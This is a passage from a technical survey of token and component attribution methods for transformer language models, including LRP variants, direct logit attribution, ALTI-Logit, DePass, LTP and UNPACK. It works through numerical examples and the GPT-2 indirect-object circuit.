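$$a_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,v_jW_O\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Attn}_i}$$

This product estimates how much the vector from $j$ raises the logit, given the vector's length, its direction and all later processing. An attention sink with a short value vector therefore scores low, even if its attention weight is large.

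*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method, which multiplied the derivatives by relevance scores instead of the attention weights. The next part of this section explains relevance scores. The 2021 version dropped them, with almost no change in deletion tests on an image classifier.

Multiplying two layers' matrices in the fourth step counts the route to the logit twice, because each derivative already covers the whole route. Suppose one token scores 1 through a single attention step and another scores 0.6 through two steps. Doubling the logit doubles the first score to 2 but quadruples the second to 2.4, which reverses their ranking. The identity matrix also gives the last position a score of at least 1. Chefer and colleagues could ignore this because their classifiers predict from a special token,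 which they leave out of the results. In a language model, the last position holds a real word, such as the final "to" in the example prompt.

### What is lost with the negative values

Chefer and colleagues criticised rollout for adding up contributions that should have cancelled, but their own method sets negative contributions to zero before averaging across heads, so they can't cancel positive ones. Suppose one head gives "Bob" a weight of 0.6 with a derivative of 2, and another gives it 0.4 with a derivative of −3. The products are 1.2 and −1.2, so the two heads together have no effect on the logit. The method replaces −1.2 with 0 and gets an average of 0.6, so "Bob" appears to support the prediction.

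A token that opposes the prediction can also get the same score as an irrelevant one. A second run that explains "Bob" minus "Alice" would recover some of this information, but not what is lost when heads cancel each other out. Keeping the signs would not work either. Each derivative already includes the sign of the effect on the final output, so a route with two negative steps would get a positive product.

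*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries two other weightings for image transformers, the complete gradient and its absolute value. The absolute value is meant to remove the classifier's influence, so it does not distinguish support from opposition.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, assigns signed scores without multiplying attention matrices. It treats the chosen output as the total "relevance" and passes this backwards through the network. The conservation principle requires each layer to pass on as much relevance as it received, so the input scores add up to the output. This is completeness with a baseline output of zero, applied to every layer.

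The standard rule for a linear layer divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_iW_{ij}$$

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2 receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its value is 4. If it has a relevance of 8 to pass on, the inputs get 8 × 6/4 = 12 and 8 × (−2)/4 = −4, which add up to 8.

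The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, the neuron's value is only 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ the inputs would get 480 and −472. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 reduces these to 80 and −78.7, but they now add up to 1.3 instead of the original 8, so most of the relevance is lost. Biases absorb relevance too, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes. Another common rule, $z^+$, counts only positive contributions, so in the first example it gives all 8 units to the first input and none to the second.

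A method can start from the chosen output and still produce scores that depend little on it. Chefer and colleagues masked image pixels from most to least relevant, either for the class the model predicted or for the true class, and measured the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better). The area for an existing LRP variant was 41.94 per cent for the predicted class and 41.93 per cent for the true class, compared with 17.03 and 16.04 per cent for their own gradient-weighted method.

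*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to a transformer, but only to measure the relevance of attention heads. Measuring the relevance of input tokens requires passing relevance through operations that the rule for linear layers does not cover.

### Why attention and normalisation break the rules

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) located the problem by treating input times gradient as a form of LRP and checking whether each operation conserves relevance.

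- **The product of weights and values.** Let an attention weight of 0.5 multiply a value of 4, which gives 2. Input times gradient credits 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the total doubles.
- **The softmax.** Scores of 2 and 0 give the first position a weight of 0.88. The derivative of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.105, so input times gradient accounts for only 2 × 0.105 = 0.21. If both scores are 0, the weight is 0.5 and there is nothing to credit it to.
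- **Normalisation.** Doubling the input of LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, so the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance left is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the constant in LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that is about one part in 100,000.

Even addition, which conserves total relevance, can produce very large relevance values. If a residual connection adds 1,001 and −1,000 to give 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts to keep them within bounds. In this example, each part becomes about +0.5, so the result no longer shows that one of them was negative.

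### Treating attention and normalisation as constant

Ali and colleagues fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisor at their values from the forward pass. Both operations are then linear, and the standard rule applies. For an attention head with weights $a_{ij}$ and inputs $x_j$ (leaving the value matrix to a separate step), it becomes

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(y_i)$$

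where $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. Relevance passes only through the value vectors, and queries and keys get none. Later work refers to this treatment of attention as CP-LRP. A programmer doesn't have to implement the rule, because marking the weights and divisors as constants and computing input times gradient gives the same scores.

In tests by Ali and colleagues, the sum of these scores closely followed the model's output, apart from small losses that they attribute to biases. When they used ordinary input times gradient on a handwritten-digit classifier, the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

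Most of the improvement over input times gradient came from treating the divisors in normalisation as constants. Ali and colleagues tested this on film reviews from SST-2, starting with a text of unknown-word tokens and restoring the real words in order of relevance. The average probability of the correct class was 0.847 for input times gradient, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with constant divisors and 0.908 with both. For rollout, it was 0.713.

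They also looked for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by using the signed scores to explain the positive output minus the negative one. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" had the strongest positive influence, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the most negative.

The feed-forward layers also need a rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP implementations for transformers had no rule for the activation function, and describes the identity rule, which passes a neuron's relevance through unchanged. This is equivalent to replacing the activation function's derivative with the neuron's output divided by its input, which is also the slope of the straight line that DecompX uses. So if all the other layers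 follow the linear rule with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, CP-LRP gives the same token scores as DecompX, except for the biases.

### AttnLRP: rules for the softmax and the product

Like other methods that use frozen attention, CP-LRP gives a token no credit for its influence on the attention weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights too. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give its rules in three steps. The product of weights and values sends half of its relevance to each. The softmax then passes the weights' half to the scores $s_j$ from which it computed them, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

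$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big)$$

Finally, each score's relevance divides equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a head has scores of 1.39 and 0 for two earlier positions, which give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and reads values of 1 and 6 from them. The output is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. AttnLRP assigns relevance of 0.4 and 0.6 to the two values and the same amounts to the two weights. The softmax rule then assigns 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.55 to the first score and 0 to the second.

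| Method | First position | Second position | Position that attends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The negative relevance makes sense because attending more to the first position would mean attending less to the second, which has the larger value, so the output would fall. But AttnLRP's relevance scores add up to 0.4 instead of 2. The rest is in the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which isn't assigned to any score. You et al. describe the rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule does not do so in general. For example, it passes on a total of zero when all the attention scores are equal.

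### The objection that the rules are arbitrary

You et al. show that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, as earlier forms of LRP do. For example, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 outputs 24. If relevance is split equally between the two factors at each product, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 when the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 when it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. In both cases, setting any one input to zero makes the output zero.

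They then built two image classifiers without a softmax, which shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two, while AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.79. However, the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, and AttnLRP's correlations with that effect were close to zero. Invariance alone therefore did not make the scores a good guide to the effect of removing a pixel.

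Chen and colleagues object more broadly that, because different rules give different scores, nobody can say what a score means or which rule is better. They also argue that one method's scores for tokens can't be compared with another's scores for components. Their own method, UNPACK, also involves choices, such as giving equal weight to a head's query, key and value, though they report that their results are stable across such choices.

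Conservation is weak support for LRP because it fixes only the total of the scores, and both 6, 6, 12 and 12, 6, 6 add up to 24. Tests can show which LRP rule works better for a given purpose, but the answer varies. On BERT classifiers, You et al. compared each rule's scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, and most of the gain came from treating attention weights as constant in the middle and later layers. On long reviews, the two were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. In deletion tests, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short texts and CP-LRP on the long ones.

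CP-LRP can be better defended against Chen and colleagues' criticism because its scores have a definite meaning when it uses the identity rule and $\varepsilon$ close to zero. Each score is then a token's exact contribution in a linear copy of the network, in which attention weights, divisors and activation ratios keep their values from the forward pass. One can still dispute whether that copy is the right thing to study.

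AttnLRP's rule of giving each factor half is harder to defend in this way. For a single product with baselines of zero, the Shapley value and integrated gradients also give each factor half. But for the product of three factors, they give each factor 8, which halving does not produce in either order. So a rule justified for one operation can still give scores for the whole network that lack that justification.

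### RelP and Grad-ELLM

RelP (relevance patching, 2025) uses relevance rules to find the heads and feed-forward layers behind a prediction. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by a derivative. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues group it with AttnLRP and another method, GIM, because all three manually change how derivatives pass backwards through parts of the transformer, without changing the forward pass.

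Normalisation shows why such a change can help. Suppose a component writes a vector of length 9 along the unembedding direction of "Alice", the rest of the stream is a perpendicular vector of length 1, and normalisation divides by the stream's total length. The logit is $9/\sqrt{82} = 0.994$, and removing the component lowers it to 0. The ordinary derivative times 9 predicts a drop of only 0.012, because lengthening a vector that already dominates the stream hardly changes the stream's direction. With the divisor held constant, the predicted drop is 0.994, which equals the actual drop.

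The change can also make the estimate worse. If the rest of the stream points in the same direction as the component's vector, the logit is 1 with or without the component. The ordinary derivative correctly predicts no effect, while holding the divisor constant attributes 0.9 to the component.

Grad-ELLM leaves the backward pass unchanged. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed it for causal decoders and compute an ordinary gradient of the predicted token's logit at each attention output $o$. In each layer, position $j$ gets the score

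$$H_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_j\; v_j\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o}\Big)$$

where $o$ is the output at the last position. They then combine the scores from selected layers. If $\lambda_j$ were the attention weight, this would be much the same product as in gradient-weighted rollout. Huang and Chan instead rescale the query–key scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, because softmax weights often concentrate on a few tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position with the lowest score therefore always gets zero, even if its value vector affects the logit strongly.

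Grad-ELLM also clips negative values, so it cannot show that a token made the prediction less likely. Because it has no rollout step, it assigns relevance to the positions that the last position attends to, not to the tokens whose information had already moved to those positions.

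## Scoring tokens by what is written to the residual stream

Rollout has no negative scores, and Grad-ELLM sets them to zero. A calculation that starts from the logit can keep them. The final residual stream is a sum of writes, so with the normalisation divisor $\sigma$ held at its value from the forward pass, the logit of a candidate token $w$ splits into one term for each write $c$ at the last position:

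$$f_w = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c (g \odot c)\cdot u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the unembedding direction of $w$ and $g$ is the learned rescaling. LayerNorm also subtracts each write's mean and adds an offset that doesn't come from any write. Researchers call each term the write's direct logit attribution. It is positive if the write raised the logit and negative if the write lowered it.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the unembedding direction is (10, 0), and the normalization has no learned rescaling. Four writes add up to (2, 14), whose root mean square is 10. Dividing by this cancels the 10 in the unembedding direction, so each write's score is its first entry.

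| Write | Vector | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 2) | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Feed-forward layer | (0, 12) | 12.0 | 0 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | (2, 14) | 14.1 | 2 |

The feed-forward layer writes by far the longest vector, but it scores 0 because it is perpendicular to the unembedding direction. Head B writes a short vector that points against that direction and scores −0.5.

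The score of 0 depends on holding the divisor fixed. Without the feed-forward layer's write, the stream would be (2, 2), the divisor would be 2, and the logit would rise from 2 to 10. A change in the divisor alone multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it affects the model's confidence but not which token ranks first.

The raw logit is also a poor quantity to explain, because its zero point is arbitrary. In GPT-2 the raw logits are around −100. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or use the difference between the logits of two candidates. When they explained the raw logit with AttnLRP, the scores added up to a negative number for 99.5 per cent of the examples. The ranking passed their deletion test on only 6 per cent of sentences, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

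We can score each context position by splitting each head's write by source position. The part from position $j$ is $a_{nj}v_jW_O$, and its dot product with the unembedding direction is its share of the logit. Suppose Head A has a weight of 0.75 on "Alice", whose value vector after the output matrix is (4, 0), and 0.25 on "Bob", whose vector is (−4, 0). The two parts are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), so the "Alice" position scores 3 and the "Bob" position scores −1. These scores are for positions, not for the tokens whose information has reached them.

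### The circuit behind the example prompt

For the prompt about Alice and Bob, we know a good deal about what the model does between the tokens and the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the computation in the smallest GPT-2 with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a prompt of this kind, but along one chosen path they replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. A large drop in the logit difference between the two names meant that the path mattered. They found 26 attention heads, out of 144, which work roughly as follows:

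1. At the second "Bob", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Bob" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "Bob".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Bob" and copy this signal to the last position.
3. The signal changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "Bob".
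4. The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Alice" and write a vector along the unembedding direction of "Alice".

Two negative name-mover heads write in the opposite direction and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

An experiment with altered prompts supports this account. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. When a sentence such as "Alice had a good day" was inserted, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. Inserting a sentence that mentioned "Bob" again had no such effect.

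Direct logit attribution finds the name-mover heads because they write at the last position, along the direction it measures. It attributes nothing to the duplicate-token heads, which write at position 9. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position, but they mainly affect where later heads attend. The second "Bob" thus influences the answer largely through attention weights, which most of the methods below treat as constants.

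### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined the split by source position with ALTI, the method that measures how much each position contributes to the output of an attention block. Let $\Delta^l_j$ be what position $j$ adds to the logit through the attention heads of layer $l$. Let $M^{l-1}_{jk}$ be the share of token $k$ in the stream at position $j$ before that layer, which ALTI estimates by multiplying the matrices of the earlier layers. The score of token $k$ is

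$$s_k = \sum_l\sum_j \Delta^l_j\, M^{l-1}_{jk}$$

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. A token that makes up half of the residual stream at the first position and a quarter at the second scores 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. A simpler version, called Logit, ignores this mixing and assumes that each position still represents only its own token.

The signs of ALTI-Logit scores come only from the last step, since the shares are never negative. If a position lowers the logit, every token mixed into that position gets part of the negative score, even if only one of them supplied the feature that lowered it. The formula also doesn't credit any token for what feed-forward layers write at the last position.

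Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores on sentence pairs in which grammar rules out one continuation. In "Eva has scared these children", "these" rules out "child". They used a set of rules to mark the words that should decide each case, then averaged 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scored marked word. A method that always ranked it third would get 0.33. On GPT-2 and several other small models, both ALTI-Logit and the simpler version consistently matched the marked words better than gradients, input times gradient or removing one token at a time. ALTI-Logit did better than the simpler version when the marked word was far from the prediction.

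This is mainly evidence of plausibility, since the rules mark the words a linguist would expect to matter. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the sentence sets for a related reason. In "many people have", the model could use either "many" or "people" to choose the verb, so marking only one would be unfair. The same problem affects the test on names, which they kept. Their rule marks only the name that is the right answer, "Alice" in our prompt. A method that ranked the second "Bob" first would score lower, although Wang and colleagues showed that the model uses it.

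### Information Flow Routes

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) apply ALTI's measure to components as well as positions. The method starts from the final stream at the last position and works back through the sums one at a time. At each sum, it scores the incoming vectors by how close they are to the result and follows only those whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 3 per cent. This produces a graph of the heads, feed-forward layers and positions that supplied most of the final vector.

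The method needs only one forward pass. For 50 name prompts, Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The graphs contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, along with several that appeared on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when the name prompts were compared with prompts containing three different names.

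The formula includes neither the predicted token nor its unembedding direction. It gives a score of zero to any vector that opposes the sum. If we apply it to all four writes in the table above, the feed-forward layer gets 73 per cent, the embedding 15, Head A 12 and Head B 0. Head A supplied the whole net logit, but its write makes up little of the final vector. So the method describes which writes make up the residual stream at the last position, and its scores are the same whichever next token the user asks about.

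### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries one vector per context token through the layers, as DecompX does, with attention weights and normalisation divisors frozen. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector at the last position with the unembedding direction, and the scores add up to the logit.

The two methods differ in how they divide a neuron's output. Instead of dividing it in proportion to each token's contribution to the neuron's input, DePass uses a softmax. If $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is token $k$'s part of the stream at position $i$, the token's share is

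$$\frac{\exp(w\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k})}{\sum_{m}\exp(w\cdot x_{i\leftarrow m})}$$

These shares are always positive and add up to 1, so they cannot become huge when contributions nearly cancel. But a token that contributed nothing to the neuron still gets a share, because exp(0) is 1. Suppose one of thirteen tokens contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. That token gets 2.72/14.72, or 18 per cent, of the output, and the other twelve share the remaining 82 per cent. With 1,000 tokens, the contributing token would get 0.3 per cent. Larger inputs make the softmax sharper, so the size of this effect depends on the neuron. A token with a negative contribution also gets part of the neuron's output, with the same sign as the other tokens' shares.

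Carrying the vectors forward lets the user stop at any layer and measure what each token contributed to any direction there. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful states inside a model, then used DePass to find which words of a misleading prompt had triggered it. On factual questions, false information in the prompt reduced the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 58 to 10 per cent. Masking the words that DePass identified raised it to 43 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for an earlier method that applied a classifier to the state at each word. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on a multiple-choice test.

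### Layer-wise Target Propagation

For a single predicted token, there is no need to carry a vector for every context token, because the calculation can run backwards. If a linear step turns a token's vector $x$ into $xW$, the score is

$$(xW)\cdot u = x\cdot(uW^\top)$$

The left side transforms every token's vector, while the right side transforms the target once. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) uses the right side. It starts with the unembedding direction at the last position and works back through the layers, computing at every position the direction in which an added vector would raise the logit. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction at its position. The same pass also scores heads and neurons.

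Jantsch and colleagues found that LTP took 129 seconds on a question-answering dataset with Llama 3.1, while DePass took 5,452 seconds. But LTP needs another backward pass to explain each additional predicted token, whereas the decomposed vectors from DePass can be compared with any number of targets.

If the attention weights and gates were frozen, this would be close to the frozen-attention gradient of Arora and colleagues. LTP also follows the queries and keys, and both factors of the gated feed-forward layer. For the softmax, it uses the same approximation as AttnLRP. It assigns half of the feed-forward output to each factor to avoid counting it twice. In an attention head, the values get half, and the queries and keys get a quarter each.

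Jantsch and colleagues set these weights by experiment. Token scores worked best with 50 to 70 per cent on the values and the ungated projection, while component scores worked best with only about 20 per cent, so they chose 50 per cent as a compromise. As with AttnLRP, the scores don't add up to the logit.

The LTP paper acknowledges that the method can miss suppression because it explains one logit and ignores the competing ones. A head that lowers the logit of "Bob" makes "Alice" more probable without changing the logit of "Alice". Explaining the difference between the two logits would capture that head's effect, but most predictions have thousands of possible competitors.

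### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, starts from direct logit attribution and passes each write's score back to whatever produced the write. It repeats two steps until all the credit has reached the embeddings:

1. Divide a component's credit among its parts, which are source positions for a head and neurons for a feed-forward layer. Each part's share depends on how much it added along the direction of interest. This is the unembedding direction for writes at the last position, and the component's own output everywhere else.
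2. Divide each part's credit among the earlier writes that led to it. For a head, one third goes to the writes behind the key, one third to those behind the query and one third to those behind the value.

The query branch can trace the suppression in the example prompt. Suppose we explain "Bob" minus "Alice", and a name-mover head has a credit of 3 for what it copied from the first "Bob". One third of that credit, 1, goes to the query. If a general preference for names added 3 to the head's attention score for that position and an S-inhibition head subtracted 2, the S-inhibition head receives negative credit, which passes through its value branch to the second "Bob".

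Dividing by the net score of 3 − 2 = 1 would give credits of 3 and −2, and this growth would compound over many layers. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which here is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The credits become 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to 0.25 instead of 1, so most of the credit on this branch is lost. Without this floor, token rankings on 15 test prompts were about as good as chance.

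UNPACK uses the unembedding direction only at the last position, so it does not track which features of an earlier write contributed to the prediction. LTP does track this because it carries the target all the way back. In their reported sensitivity tests, Chen and colleagues vary the floor and the rule for dividing credit among parts, but not the three weights, which are each one third.

### What the repeated name does

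The second "Bob" affects the model's prediction of "Bob" in two opposing ways. Heads can copy the name to the output, but the second "Bob" also triggers the signal that suppresses it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues compared 100 prompts of this kind with controls in which no name repeats, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". In the control, the credit "Carol" gets for predicting "Carol" measures copying without suppression, and the credit it gets for predicting "Bob" measures what any name in that position would receive.

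The table gives each token's credit as a percentage of the prompt's total positive credit. All the targets are differences from the logit of "Alice".

| Method | "Carol" for "Carol" | "Carol" for "Bob" | First "Bob" for "Bob" | Second "Bob" for "Bob" | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 4.8 | undefined |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 43.7 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
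| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

The suppression index is 0 if a repeated name keeps all its credit for copying and 1 if it keeps none. Its numerator is the credit "Carol" receives for predicting "Carol" minus the credit the second "Bob" receives for predicting "Bob". Its denominator is the same credit for "Carol" minus the credit "Carol" receives for predicting "Bob". For UNPACK the index is (23.9 − 7.3)/(23.9 − 8.7) = 1.09. It is above 1 because the repeated name receives slightly less credit for predicting itself than an unrelated name receives in the same place.

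Information Flow Routes gives "Carol" a score of 7.2 for either target because the target does not enter its formula. CP-LRP scores the second "Bob" much lower than an unrepeated name, even though it freezes attention. This is probably because the name-mover heads already attend less to "Bob" in the forward pass, so they copy less of it. CP-LRP's scores reflect the reduced copying, but the method cannot attribute that reduction to the second "Bob".

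Chen and colleagues caution that there is no ground truth for these numbers, so a higher index does not mean a method is better. The suppression also does not always outweigh the copying. In GPT-2, the second "Bob" still had a positive score of 7.3. Its score was negative in three of the five Pythia models they tried (−18.1, −39.6 and −29.3) and slightly positive in the other two.

UNPACK's routes can show whether one head affects another through the query or the key, which a token score cannot. For the name-mover heads, an S-inhibition head was typically the largest contributor to the query, and one appeared among the query's contributors on every prompt. Among the key's contributors, the highest-placed S-inhibition head typically ranked only tenth, and one appeared less than half of the time. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding, by intervention, that the S-inhibition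 heads act through the query. The ranks exclude the first layer, whose heads would otherwise fill the top places.

### The assumptions that replace the old ones

None of these five methods runs the model on artificial inputs between a baseline and the text, as integrated gradients does. They also use the value vectors, which limits how much credit attention sinks receive. Chen and colleagues checked this in UNPACK by dividing credit according to attention weights alone. The opening marker then became the top-scored token on 32 per cent of the name prompts. Under the normal rule it never ranked first, although it still received 19 per cent of the positive credit.

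The methods differ in how far they deal with rollout's other omissions, and each relies on a rule of its own.

| Method | Where the predicted token enters | Negative scores | Credit for influencing attention | Main chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | At the last write | Yes | None | Closeness to the output, for mixing |
| Information Flow Routes | Nowhere | No | None | Closeness to the output |
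| DePass | At the end, for each token's vector | Yes | None | Softmax shares for neurons |
| LTP | At every step back | Yes | A quarter each to query and key | Weights for the branches |
| UNPACK | At the last write | Yes | A third each to query and key | Weights for the branches, and the floor |

All five methods hold the normalisation divisor fixed, but the choice about how to treat attention is harder to avoid. A method can freeze the attention weights and ignore what determined them, or it can give credit to queries and keys, in which case it must decide how to divide credit between choosing a source and supplying the content.

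### Indirect effects, erased writes and self-repair

Direct logit attribution alone misses indirect effects, such as those of the duplicate-token heads. The methods that trace credit back were developed partly to address this, and they can assign credit to an early component through the later components that use its output, as far as their rules allow.

A write can also get a large direct score even if a later head erases it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, possibly to free space in the stream. Suppose an early head writes (4, 0), and a later head reads this and writes (−4, 0). Direct attribution gives them scores of 4 and −4 times the same factor, which look like strong evidence for and against the prediction. But removing the early head would change nothing, because the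 later head would then have nothing to erase.

Tracing solves this problem if it keeps signed vectors. The later head's write depends on the early head's write through the value vectors, so a full trace attributes both the 4 and the −4 to the same origin, and they cancel. This fails if the later head erases because its attention changed, since tracing with frozen attention omits that dependence.

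An ablation may also change what other components do. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally contributed little had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, since it switches off random parts of a model during training and so favours models with backups. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout.

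The compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared each head's direct effect on the logit with the change in the logit when the head was ablated by replacing its output with its output on other text. Without compensation, the change would be equal and opposite to the direct effect. If a head adds 2 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have restored 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this repair, but ablating them still made a small, noticeable difference.

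Self-repair makes it hard to check contribution scores by ablation. The name-mover heads supplied the answer in the original forward pass, so their high scores were accurate for that pass. But a user who relied on the scores to predict what would happen without those heads would be badly wrong.

### Constant credit and causal effect

First-layer components raise the opposite difficulty because their credit stays roughly constant across prompts. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a duplicate-token head in the fourth layer supplied 4.4 per cent of the credit behind the S-inhibition heads on the name prompts and 0.2 per cent on the controls, while a first-layer head supplied 13.9 and 14.4 per cent. A reader who saw only the results for the name prompts would conclude that the first-layer head was three times as important for the task.

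Comparing with a control prompt removes most of this constant credit, as it removed the generic heads from Information Flow Routes, but the result then depends on the choice of control. Ferrando and Voita illustrate this with a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. If the control replaces 32 with 01, the same heads stay important, because most numbers are still above 01 and the model still has to exclude 00. If the control uses 00, the heads that compare numbers become less important. Many ordinary prompts also have no obvious control.

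There is some evidence that contributions track causal effects on average. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the effects of actual patching on 200 name prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attributed this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

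Chen and colleagues tested whether the strength of a component's connections to later layers predicts the damage from cutting them. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, rank correlations within a layer ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Both results make it more credible that the calculations follow real dependencies, but they concern components, and neither shows that a token's score predicts the effect of removing that token.

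### What frozen attention leaves out

Researchers at Anthropic found that freezing attention limited their attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph for this prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" in the context to "Sally" in the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this unhelpful because the interesting question is why the model attended to that word and not another. They say the missing information makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

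Their remedy uses the attention score before the softmax, which is a product of a query and a key. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $p_a$ and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $r_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$q\cdot k = \sum_a\sum_b\,(p_aW_Q)\cdot(r_bW_K)$$

They call these terms QK attributions. To choose which heads to examine, they also compute how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head. Across many layers, there would be too many chains of heads to do this, so they break the graph at every layer by describing the residual stream there in terms of features.

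In the "Sally" example, the heads that carried the name had high scores for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and Kamath and colleagues suspect self-repair is the reason so many were needed. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

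Another case shows that the attention pattern can be the main part of the computation. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The decisive features in both graphs received input from similar features on "banana", so those features did not explain the different answers. The two cases differed in which heads carried the input. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

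QK attributions explain the score for one position, but an attention weight also depends on the scores for all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" because something lowered its scores for other positions, and finding such effects still requires manual inspection. The method reports what a head copied and why it attended there as separate results, so unlike LTP and UNPACK, it does not need to weigh queries and keys against values. This also means it no longer produces a single score for each context token.

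## Head-to-head tests of the methods

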